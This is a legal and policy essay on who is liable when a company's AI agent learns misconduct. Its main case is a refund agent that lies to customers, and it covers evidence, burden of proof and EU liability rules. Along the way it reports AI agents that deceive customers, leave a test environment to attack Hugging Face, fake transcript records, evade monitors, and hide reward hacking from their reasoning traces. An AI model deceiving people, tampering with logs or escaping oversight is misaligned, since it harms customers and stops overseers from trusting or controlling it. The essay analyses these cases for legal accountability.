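A company can monitor only for misconduct it has some idea of, and an agent may learn something nobody there imagined. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, a model may answer the same question differently each time, so engineers cannot always reproduce a particular reply, and it may show behaviour or abilities that its makers did not expect. Criminal law has usually dealt with technology by focusing on the person who operated it, but the operator of such a model may have had nothing wrong in mind.

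A court has to find a guilty mind for an offence such as fraud, while for a negligence claim it has to decide whether the company should have foreseen what the agent did.

Prosecutors who cannot find a guilty mind in the company may instead charge the individual closest to the harm. After Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In the refund case, they might charge a complaints clerk who had no say in how the retailer scored its agent.

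Four approaches would let a court look for the company's own state of mind without first finding a guilty individual. Their results depend partly on how long the fraud has lasted. Suppose again that the agent cheats 1,000 customers a day. After a week, 7,000 people have lost money and hardly anyone has complained, because most are still waiting for their refunds. After three months, about 90,000 have lost money, and several thousand others have come back to insist on their refunds.

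### Inferring intent from a pattern

On Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis wrote that the search for liability "quickly aborts" when software did the thinking, because there is no employee's mind to examine. But juries can't see into a person's mind either, so they infer what people intended from what they did. Someone who leaves a shop once with an unpaid item may have forgotten it, but forgetfulness probably doesn't explain doing so every Saturday.

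Diamantis would let juries reason about companies in the same way, by "inference to the best explanation from acts and surrounding circumstances", as quoted on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work. Diamantis also argues that this method matches psychologists' findings on how people ordinarily blame groups.

After a week, a jury would know that every false message had favoured the retailer. If mistakes were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of 20 in a row favouring the retailer would be about one in a million. But some innocent faults also favour only one side. A broken link to the payment system leaves customers unpaid and never pays anyone twice, so a jury could still reasonably believe the false messages were accidental.

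The jury could also consider how the retailer had responded to complaints by the third month. If it paid each customer who insisted, closed the file and never checked whether others were waiting, it would be harder to believe that what happened was an accident. The jury might infer that the retailer knew what was happening and was content to profit from it.

However, the best explanation for the pattern may be that the software learned to lie and nobody noticed. A shoplifter's habits are evidence of the shoplifter's state of mind, but if nobody at the retailer knew about the lies, the pattern is mainly evidence of what the training rewarded. Diamantis can reply that the jury should judge the company as a whole, including its software. That would require a rule for deciding which software counts as part of the company, such as the control-and-benefit test, and the jury would still have to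 call something "knowledge" even though no person knew it.

### Stand-ins for intent, foresight and care

Mukherjee and Chang start with the agent's design. They treat its goal, its ability to predict and its safeguards as evidence about the people who built and used it. They do not think that an AI system has a mind.

A court can examine a system's goal in place of intent, because developers have to write down what the system should maximise or build it into the training examples. Rewarding a system specifically for getting round copyright protection is direct evidence of an intention to infringe. A broad goal, such as maximising users' engagement "at all costs", suggests recklessness or negligence. The retailer's score is a broad goal, because an agent can also raise it honestly.

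Mukherjee and Chang argue that a company should not be able to call a harm unforeseeable if its own system predicted it. American courts already use internal documents to show what a company knew. In a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto, a California court relied on Ford's own cost-benefit analyses as evidence that it knew about the car's fuel-system risks. If the refund agent's logs contained a warning that customers would stop asking once told their money was on its way, a court could treat the retailer as having known this. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, which means the law treats people as knowing what they should have known.

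Mukherjee and Chang would also count what a model absorbed from its training data as evidence that a harm was foreseeable. This seems to go too far. A language model trained on much of the internet has absorbed accounts of nearly every known fraud and most other harms, so its developer could almost never claim that a harm was unforeseeable. A logged warning about the conduct is much better evidence, if the log is reliable.

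Mukherjee and Chang judge a company's care by its safeguards, using the usual comparison between the cost of a precaution and the harm it would prevent on average. If the nightly check costs £20,000 a year and would cut the customers' loss from £10 million to £100,000, it is worth running when the agent has more than about a one in 500 chance a year of learning to deceive. The retailer does not need a precise forecast of that chance to see that it should run the check.

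Showing that other shops had no such check would not help the retailer much either. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time. Mukherjee and Chang apply the same reasoning to developers who ignore warnings in their own systems' logs.

How long the fraud lasted matters much less under this approach than under Diamantis's. The retailer chose the score and left out the check before the agent sent its first false message, so the main evidence against the retailer is the same after a week as after three months. But that evidence suggests carelessness, or perhaps recklessness, rather than fraud, because English fraud law requires actual knowledge, not just constructive knowledge. The framework would therefore help customers who sue more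 than it would help a prosecutor.

### Intent in a company's systems

In *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and practices. Under this theory, which Bant calls "systems intentionality", a company that adopts a system intends whatever the system ordinarily does, even if no individual understands all of it.

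O'Sullivan, in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model*, illustrates the theory with Crown, an Australian casino company. Crown's cashiers combined several deposits from the same gambler into one database entry. Staff checking for money laundering saw only the combined entry and missed signs that the separate deposits might have revealed. An inquiry led by Patricia Bergin rejected the allegation that Crown had turned a blind eye, because its staff had been looking and "it was just that they could not see". A later royal commissioner, who considered the system itself, doubted that Crown had helped money launderers inadvertently. Crown had chosen to combine the deposits, must have understood that this hid the details, and had received warnings from outsiders.

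Australia's highest court considered similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about Captain Cook College, whose students could pay for courses with government loans. The college knew that some people might enrol without realising it or might be unsuitable for the course. According to the judgment, the college removed safeguards against these risks. The court unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory, as Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* explains.

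Two of the seven judges went further. Justice Gordon wrote that companies "think" and act through systems, and Justice Edelman reasoned that a court can establish a company's state of mind without evidence about any responsible individual. Both concluded that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally.

Opinions differ on how much this changes the law. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* calls the decision "a portal to a brand-new world" and expects it to reach wrongdoing through AI. Bant (2024), in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, thought the two judges' reasoning arguably applied to criminal as well as civil law. But Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, describes the court's endorsement of the theory as partial and limited by the issues in the case, although two more judges arguably supported Gordon's analysis. The case also concerned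 a civil penalty under consumer law, and it did not test what happens when no human knew about the wrong, because at least one person, the chief executive, knew enough to be liable.

The refund case also differs in that the college removed protections against a known risk, while the retailer never had a nightly check and may not have realised that it needed one. After a week, it would be a stretch to say that the retailer intended its agent to lie, because the agent had not learned to lie when the retailer adopted it. By the third month, the agent lies routinely, and the retailer has kept it running through thousands of complaints. Bant's theory then supports a finding of intent much more strongly. It might support one even in the first week if the retailer had switched off an existing check to save money.

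Agents that keep learning pose a further problem for this theory, because the system a company is running may no longer be the one it adopted. It would be true to say that the retailer adopted "a system that answers refund requests", and also true to say that it adopted "a system that learns whichever reply keeps the most money". Lying is not an ordinary result of adopting the first, but it looks much more ordinary as a result of adopting the second.

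### Blaming the company's culture

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a court can already treat a company as having intended an offence if the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to it, or failed to require compliance with the Code. In theory, this seems well suited to companies in which no one person knows all the relevant facts.

The corporate culture approach has achieved very little in practice. O'Sullivan reports that in about 25 years no case had applied these provisions through trial to judgment. Culture is a vague idea, and lawyers disagree about how to identify it objectively. Even if a prosecutor proved that a culture was bad, it would be unclear whether that amounted to negligence, recklessness, dishonesty or intention. The Law Commission rejected the approach for England and Wales. It spoke more favourably of Bant's theory, but preferred the failure-to-prevent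 model to both.

A court might learn little from the retailer's culture in the first week. The staff could be honest while an agent with a badly chosen score cheats customers. Three months of ignored complaints would be better evidence that the company tolerates dishonesty. By then, however, a court could reach the same conclusion under Bant's theory by examining how the retailer handled complaints, which is easier to prove than a culture.

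### How precisely a company must foresee the harm

A negligence claim does not require proof of a guilty mind, but it still depends on foreseeability. A company whose agent has done something new may argue that nobody could have predicted it. Whether that defence succeeds depends largely on how precisely the court describes what the agent did.

An old American case shows how courts can find fault when nobody foresaw how the harm would happen. A worker was cleaning a machine with gasoline in a room with an open flame. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire and ran back, and the machine exploded. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that the court imposed liability even though nobody could have foreseen the burning rat, because an explosion was just the kind of accident to expect from using gasoline near an open flame.

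The refund fraud could similarly have at least three descriptions.

- The agent will tell customers that it has sent refunds when it has not. At the retailer, nobody foresaw this.
- An agent scored on the money it keeps may deceive customers to keep more. After the vending tests of 2026, this is public knowledge.
- Software may cause harm. This has always been true.

The third description is too broad because it would make every harm foreseeable while giving the retailer no precaution to take except not using software. The first is too narrow because it would excuse almost any company whose agent worded a familiar lie in a new way. The second seems about right because it points to a precaution. A retailer that knows its agent may lie about money can compare what the agent promises with what the retailer pays.

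Hilbert (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Davis, defends a similar rule in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. Under this rule, a company would be liable for an output it neither intended nor predicted if people's deliberate choices made that category of output a foreseeable risk. Every learning system starts with a goal that a human chose, and other people then choose its training data, its job and its safeguards. Hilbert would grade each person's blame from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence, depending on how specific their intention was and what they knew or should have known.

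Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die sets the odds but does not choose any particular roll. The maker can work out in advance that five sixes in a row will come up about once in 7,800 attempts. A company whose agent sends 10,000 messages a day should expect a reply that unlikely more than once a day.

The comparison with a die assumes more knowledge than developers have, since nobody has a full list of the strategies an agent might find. The odds also change during training. The retailer cannot calculate them, but it can know which way they are likely to move, because training makes behaviour that scores well more common.

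A poorly chosen score can cause harm that nobody wanted, as happened in American health care. The designers of an algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care used past spending as a measure of medical need. Hilbert notes that, as a result, the Black patients it selected were sicker than the White patients it selected. The designers had no malicious purpose, but they could have asked whether spending was a good measure of need. The retailer could likewise have asked whether money kept was a good measure of customer service.

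Hilbert goes too far, though, in suggesting that unexpected conduct in pursuit of a human's goal "deepens" the responsibility of whoever set it. The article relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's argument that people intend the means they take to their ends, but the retailer's manager chose only the end, and the agent found the means. Anscombe's argument fits a manager who learns about the lies and lets them continue. A manager who never learns about them may still have been careless. Hilbert also attributes the Hugging Face attack to asking a model only to score well, but OpenAI's instructions had ruled out the shortcuts the agents sought.

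### When a risk becomes foreseeable

American agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Kolt explains that under this law an employer or other principal can be liable for carelessly selecting, training, keeping or supervising an agent, even if the agent exceeded its authority. But the principal is liable only for foreseeable harm. Kolt generally finds this limit justified for human agents, but is unsure that it suits AI agents, whose behaviour is highly unpredictable and hard for outsiders to observe.

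A company might escape liability by using an agent that nobody understands. Kolt cites a similar warning from the legal scholar Matthew Oliver that if principals are liable only for agents they control, operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. Kolt suggests that courts could instead consider who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Judging foreseeability by the kind of harm also addresses much of the problem, since a company can know that its agent may deceive people without understanding how the model works.

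In *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, co-director Ryan Calo doubted that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed. He said the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. This is a demanding version of recklessness, since lawyers more often use "substantially certain" to define intention or knowledge. A prosecutor would have a better chance under the ordinary, lower standard of recklessness, but the case would still not be easy.

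Calo also thought it "shouldn't be so hard" to show that a company could have anticipated such an attack now that attacks had begun. In August, eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reported that OpenAI's developers had not anticipated their models leaving the test environment. That excuse was imperfect even then, because one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in May. A developer that offered the same excuse in December 2026 would have to explain why it had ignored months of public reports.

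The date also matters for deployers, because a court should judge a retailer by what a careful retailer would have known at the time. A retailer that launched its refund agent in 2024 had a better excuse than one that launched it after the simulated vending-machine tests. But a retailer also decides each day to keep the agent running, so if it learns of new risks and does not check for them, having been careful at launch will not help it much. Public reports are also weaker evidence of recklessness than of negligence, because recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, and a shop manager may never have read the reports.

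### Hindsight and harm that care cannot stop

Defendants have good reason to fear that harm will look foreseeable once it has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Others saw similar evidence but also learned that a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

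Judging foreseeability by the kind of harm could worsen hindsight bias, because a lawyer who already knows what the agent did can choose a category that includes it. "Agents may do anything that raises their score" would cover almost every case of learned misconduct. Courts can limit this bias by requiring evidence from before the harm, such as a published incident, a test result or the company's own risk assessment, and by asking which precaution that evidence would have suggested. Some hindsight would remain, but a judge would have some basis for rejecting a category that nobody had used before the case.

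A company may also foresee a harm but be unable to prevent it. Suppose a careful retailer tests its agent, penalises false statements, checks every night that promised payments were made and reads a sample of conversations. The agent still learns to talk some customers out of asking for refunds, with accurate answers that leave them thinking they have no claim. The nightly check misses this because no payment was promised, and each conversation looks fine by itself. By the time a reviewer notices, 300 people have lost £100 each. It was well known that agents could mislead customers, but it is hard to say what else this retailer should have done, short of not using an agent.

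A rule based on care would excuse that retailer and leave the customers with their losses unless some other law helped them. This problem leads Hawthorne to question negligence as a framework for agents, and it is one reason Weil and others argue for strict liability. Excusing the retailer is less troubling in criminal law, because a conviction should express blame and this retailer has done little to deserve any.

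Fault is even harder to find when the harm is wholly new. Suppose that the agents of many retailers independently learn to send refunds in the same minute each night because fees are lowest then, and the rush shuts down a small bank. No agent has deceived anyone, and no retailer had reason to expect the result. Even some strict liability rules would not apply, including the one that made John Rylands pay for his burst reservoir. In 1994 the House of Lords held that a tannery was not liable under that rule for spilled solvent that had polluted a water company's borehole, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. A legislature that wants companies to pay for wholly new harm from AI agents would have to make that clear in the law.

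The table compares the four models in these three cases. The vicarious and failure-to-prevent models currently usually require a human offender, so their entries show how they would apply if a legislature or court had extended them to AI agents.

| Model | Foreseen in kind and preventable: false refund messages | Foreseen in kind but not preventable: customers talked out of claims | Wholly new: refunds that shut down a bank |
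|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Guilty only if a senior manager committed the offence, for example by knowingly letting the lies continue | Not guilty, because no senior manager had a guilty mind | Not guilty |
| Vicarious, extended to agents | Probably guilty, with stronger evidence of intent in the third month than in the first week | Possibly guilty under the basic rule, but probably not if the court also requires fault by the company | Probably not guilty, because nothing suggests a wrongful intent |
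| Failure to prevent, extended to agents | Guilty, because the retailer left out a cheap and obvious check | Not guilty if the retailer proves that its precautions were reasonable | Probably not guilty, because it was reasonable to have no precaution against this harm |
| Strict liability | Pays the customers' losses | Pays the customers' losses | Pays if the rule covers unforeseeable kinds of harm and the bank can prove the cause |

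## Who has to prove what, and who holds the evidence

A court can apply these rules only to proven facts. In the refund case, most of the evidence is in the files of the retailer and the company that trained its agent. The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence leaves the court unsure.

| Model | What the prosecutor or customer must prove | Standard | What the retailer must prove | Who holds the proof |
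|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | A senior manager committed the fraud, which requires knowing that the messages were or might be untrue, dishonesty, and intending a gain or loss | Beyond reasonable doubt | Nothing | Retailer |
| Vicarious (US federal rule) | An employee of any rank committed the fraud with a guilty mind, in the course of the job and partly to benefit the retailer | Beyond reasonable doubt | Nothing | Retailer, and also the developer if courts extend the rule to agents |
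| Failure-to-prevent (section 199) | The retailer is a large organisation, and an associated person committed a listed fraud intending to benefit it or its client | Beyond reasonable doubt | Its procedures were reasonable, or it was reasonable to have none (more likely than not) | Retailer for its procedures, developer for tests of the model |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the customer's loss | More likely than not | Nothing | Customer for the message and bank statement, retailer for payment records |

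The false messages are easy to prove, because every customer received one and a bank statement shows that no money arrived. State of mind usually decides the criminal cases. A prosecutor would look for the complaint reports that reached the head of customer operations and for anything the manager wrote back. If the manager heard about the complaints only in conversation, there may be no written record.

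The retailer also bears a burden of proof under section 199, and it may need the developer's help to meet it. To show that it chose a suitable model, the retailer might want the developer's test results on deception, but an ordinary customer contract may not entitle it to see them.

The refund customers would have to prove the least under strict liability, but a victim must still know whom to sue, and Hugging Face at first did not know.

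### What an agent leaves behind

The refund agent could leave a record of nearly everything it did, whereas a dishonest clerk leaves only a few emails and an unreliable memory of events. The agent's message log would show what it told each customer, and the payment log would show that it sent no money. Its instructions and score would show what the retailer asked for. Test results would show what the retailer or developer knew before launch, and approval records would show which employee accepted the risk.

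An investigator could also rerun the agent, which is impossible with a clerk. The investigator could give the same refund requests to the January and March versions of the model to find out roughly when it learned to lie. This works only if someone saved both versions. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what agents do, would also save the model's settings and every response it received from other software, so that a rerun starts from the same conditions.

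Sardianos and colleagues worry mainly that the record is "produced by the suspects". Tamper-proof storage can show that nobody altered an entry, but not that the log is complete. They would therefore record agents from outside the agents' reach and number the entries, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. The worry is realistic, because an agent in the Hugging Face case tested a way to fake the record. In one transcript, METR found a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

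English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. That presumption helped prosecutors use figures from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices. The Ministry of Justice asked in January 2025 whether the law should change. The presumption looks even less suitable for software that has a goal and can sometimes edit its own logs.

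### Whether a reasoning trace shows why the agent acted

Suppose the refund agent's reasoning trace read, "Say the refund has gone and she will stop asking." A prosecutor would show the jury that line on the first day of trial, but a trace may leave out what produced the agent's answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning trace reveals what influenced its answer by giving the model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the trace mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

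Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a customer who sees only the final message would miss most of them. These percentages are approximate, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways.

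Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted reasons in the reasoning traces of three models. One question asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the planted text told the model to leave out Einstein. Across 50 questions of this kind, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of answers without the planted text and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason given. Changing a trace can therefore change what a model does.

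The researchers then asked the models why they had left the name out. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the models disclosed it in only 1% to 18% of cases and otherwise gave respectable but unrelated explanations. When the planted reason was milder, they disclosed it in 14% to 71% of cases. A court should therefore give very little weight to an agent's later explanation of its conduct, and treat a trace written before the act as better evidence.

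Traces tend to be faithful when a model needs written reasoning to do the task, according to research that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews. An attack on another company's servers takes many steps, so its traces are likely to be informative, but a false sentence about a refund takes almost no planning. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) found that models trained into simple cheats mentioned them inconsistently. Mentions were even rarer in a study by Chen and colleagues, where a model that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints in its traces less than 2% of the time. The refund agent could easily have learned to lie without writing down a reason.

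Newer models may leave less written reasoning to examine. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored, and that it can do many more tasks without any written reasoning. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though mostly in tests that told it to try, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish, and finds that none reports a full set of tests of whether a model's written reasoning matches its actual reasoning.

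An English court could probably admit a trace as evidence, since the hearsay rule in criminal cases covers statements by people. If a trace contained a plan to deceive and the agent then carried it out in thousands of messages, that would be good evidence that the agent's conduct served a goal and was not a software fault. An innocent-looking trace would do little to help the retailer, because models often leave out what influenced them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers who use traces as evidence should test whether they represent the model's decision process. Courts could reasonably ask a party that relies on a trace to do the same.

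A reasoning trace can count as a warning that the retailer could have read in its logs, even if the trace doesn't accurately show why the agent lied.

The retailer may not have the traces. Hao and colleagues left commercial models out of their experiment because the developers do not make the raw traces public. If the retailer cannot get its agent's traces, another company would hold the best evidence about that agent.

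### What one investigation took

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what a prosecutor would face. METR planned two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. Its three investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, mainly to have AI agents read the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

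The investigators' access to evidence depended on OpenAI's cooperation. They first received about 285 transcripts, and got a much fuller set only after pointing out how limited the first one was. Even the fuller set seems to have covered only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question or rerun the prototype behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

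The AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. A defence lawyer would emphasise that, in one case, the analysis did not clearly call it deceptive when an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description.

The inquiry also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the origin of the behaviour in training, although a trial about reasonable precautions would depend largely on both. A prosecutor could compel documents that METR had to request, but would also have to prove the case to a much higher standard, against a company that was no longer cooperating. The refund case would take far less work to investigate, because comparing two lists would establish most of it.

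### Making the company prove its care

Slabe defends the reverse burden in section 199 by saying that "the onus sits where the evidence sits". The retailer knows which checks it ran, why it rejected others and who read the results. A prosecutor would have to reconstruct all this from outside and then prove that it wasn't good enough. Under an ordinary burden of proof, the retailer benefits from keeping poor records.

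The objection is that a jury may have to convict a company that it thinks could well be innocent. Suppose the jurors think there is a 40% chance that the retailer's procedures were reasonable. The ordinary rule would require them to acquit, because that is a reasonable doubt, but section 199 requires them to convict, because the retailer has not shown that its procedures were more likely reasonable than not.

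European human-rights law permits presumptions of guilt within limits. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man had collected a trunk containing cannabis at a Paris airport, and French customs law presumed him guilty because he possessed the drugs. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction. It held that states must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence.

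British judges have decided case by case whether defendants must prove a defence or only give some evidence for it. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the defendant had carried a bag of cocaine and said that he did not know what was in it. The statute appeared to make him prove this, with a possible life sentence if he failed. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought that he should only have to give some evidence for his claim, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the Lords upheld a requirement that a man found drunk in charge of a car prove that he was not likely to drive it. In a linked case about belonging to a banned terrorist organisation, they reduced the burden so that the defendant only had to give some evidence for his defence.

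The closest precedent for section 199 is *R v Davies* (2002), in which the Court of Appeal upheld a statute requiring an employer to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable to keep people safe. Like the retailer, the employer knew the facts, had chosen to run the business and did not risk prison. Fraud carries more stigma than a safety breach, but the prosecutor must first prove that somebody committed fraud, so section 199 would probably survive a challenge.

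The argument is weaker for Slabe's proposed offence. Because that offence requires no underlying crime, the company would have to disprove everything that makes it blameworthy.

A legislature could choose the lighter burden from *Lambert*. The retailer would have to produce some evidence of reasonable procedures, such as its test results and alert records, and the prosecutor would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the procedures were inadequate. This would bring the company's records into court without allowing a conviction if reasonable doubt remained. The lighter burden should be enough for the refund agent, since a prosecutor can easily show that nobody compared promises with payments. It would be much less effective against the developer of an advanced model, whose experts could raise a reasonable doubt that almost any safeguard was inadequate. The full burden is easier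 to justify there, if the penalty is a fine and the law specifies what records a careful company should have.

### The European Union's civil rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive eases the burden of proof for some civil claims. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but gets help with each difficult step.

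A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Parts of the directive suit learning agents. A court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after sale, but not if software or updates under its control caused the defect. It can also escape liability if scientific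 knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

But the refund customers would get nothing under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that is not used professionally. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help Hugging Face either. It would help someone whose agent wiped the family photographs from a home computer. The directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 has similar limits on loss.

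The 27 member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published its draft law in September 2025. People generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their own country has put it into law, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to use the old rules for a while.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims, including claims by companies and, where national law allows them, claims for purely financial loss. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) describes its two main features as disclosure duties for high-risk AI systems and a rebuttable presumption of causation.

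That presumption would have helped the customer in the refund case. A customer can show that the retailer chose a careless score and that the agent lied. It is harder to show that the score caused the lie, because nobody can fully explain how training led from one to the other. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that it did once the customer had proved the carelessness and shown that it had probably influenced the agent. However, the refund agent would probably not have counted as high-risk. The presumption would then have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove, and the disclosure duties would not have applied.

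### Keeping records or avoiding them

Each rule also affects which records a company chooses to create. Under the identification model, a written warning to a senior manager is dangerous for the company, and an unwritten one is safer. Under the vicarious model, logs are a risk for the same reason that the model can discourage monitoring. The retailer has little use for evidence of its own care under strict liability, and payment logs mostly help its customers.

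The failure-to-prevent model rewards companies for documenting their checks, because a company without those records will struggle to prove the checks took place. It does not reward keeping every kind of record. WilmerHale points out that stored prompts give investigators a new source of evidence of an employee's dishonesty. A company might therefore keep its test reports for years and delete its prompts after a month.

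Disclosure rules have a similar gap. The Product Liability Directive requires a company to hand over evidence at its disposal, which cannot include a log that never existed. In England, someone who destroys documents they know or suspect are relevant to a Serious Fraud Office investigation can go to prison, but that offence does not cover a company's failure to create them. Sardianos and colleagues suggest that deployers publish a signed statement of what they will record before an agent starts work. A court could then distinguish records the company never promised to keep from records that went missing.

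Few laws directly require such records. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for high-risk systems and report serious incidents, but a refund agent is probably not high-risk. Private British companies must keep accounting records for three years, and public ones for six. That would preserve records of the refund payments, but not necessarily the messages or the traces.

Reporting duties fall mainly on the developers of the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois require them to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the Hugging Face attack arguably did not qualify. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or similarly serious harm. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test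 designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's later finding that some had faked parts of their transcripts makes deception easier to argue, although the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. Proving the increased risk of catastrophe would still be hard. Even when these laws apply, they require little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI also reported the attack to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

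A badly designed reporting duty can also reduce what companies know. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it has a reason to do fewer of them or do them less carefully. They recommend setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies that look for problems do not suffer for it.

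Congress had several bills to consider. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create a voluntary reporting system, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also override the three state reporting laws, but not state rules for deployers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

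None of these reporting rules would require the retailer to keep its agent's messages. A duty to store the messages, instructions and payment records for six years, the usual time limit for a contract claim in England, would cost a large retailer little. Data-protection law would limit which personal details it could keep. The retailer can keep raw traces and old versions of the model only if the developer agrees to supply or store them.

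## How liability on deployers reaches the developers who train the models

The retailer can check its agent's messages and change the agent's score, but only the developer can retrain the model. If customers and prosecutors pursue only the retailer, the developer has reason to spend more on safety only when some of the retailer's costs reach the developer. Retailers might pay more for safer models or negotiate contracts that make the developer share their losses. A retailer that has compensated its customers might sue the developer, and an insurer might charge more to cover a riskier model. A legislature can also make the developer directly liable.

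### Two hundred retailers and one training fix

Suppose the developer supplies the same model to 200 similar retailers for a year. Each retailer runs the thorough monitoring programme from the earlier example, which leaves a 4% chance of a £10 million fraud, or £0.4 million of expected harm. Across all 200, the expected harm is £80 million. The developer could halve it by spending £30 million on better training, for example by removing tasks that reward deception. Spending £30 million to avoid £40 million of harm is worthwhile for society.

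A developer that pays for none of the harm gains nothing directly from the fix. If it pays for half, the fix saves it £20 million, £10 million less than the fix costs. It gains from making the fix on its own initiative only if it pays for more than three quarters of the harm.

The developer might also make the fix because retailers would pay for it. A retailer that bears all the harm its agent causes would save £0.2 million with the better model. If the developer raised its price by £0.17 million, it would collect £34 million from the 200 retailers, and both sides would be better off. These sums assume that penalties or extra damages make the fraud costly for the retailer, since repaying the refunds alone would not.

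| Who bears the £80m of harm | Can retailers see that the fixed model is safer? | Developer's own saving | Most that retailers would pay | Is the £30m fix worthwhile for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers | Yes | £0 | £40m | Yes |
| Retailers | No | £0 | £0 | No |
| Half each | Yes | £20m | £20m | Yes |
| Half each | No | £20m | £0 | No |
| Developer | Yes or no | £40m | £0 | Yes |
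| Customers, who never claim | Yes or no | £0 | £0 | No |

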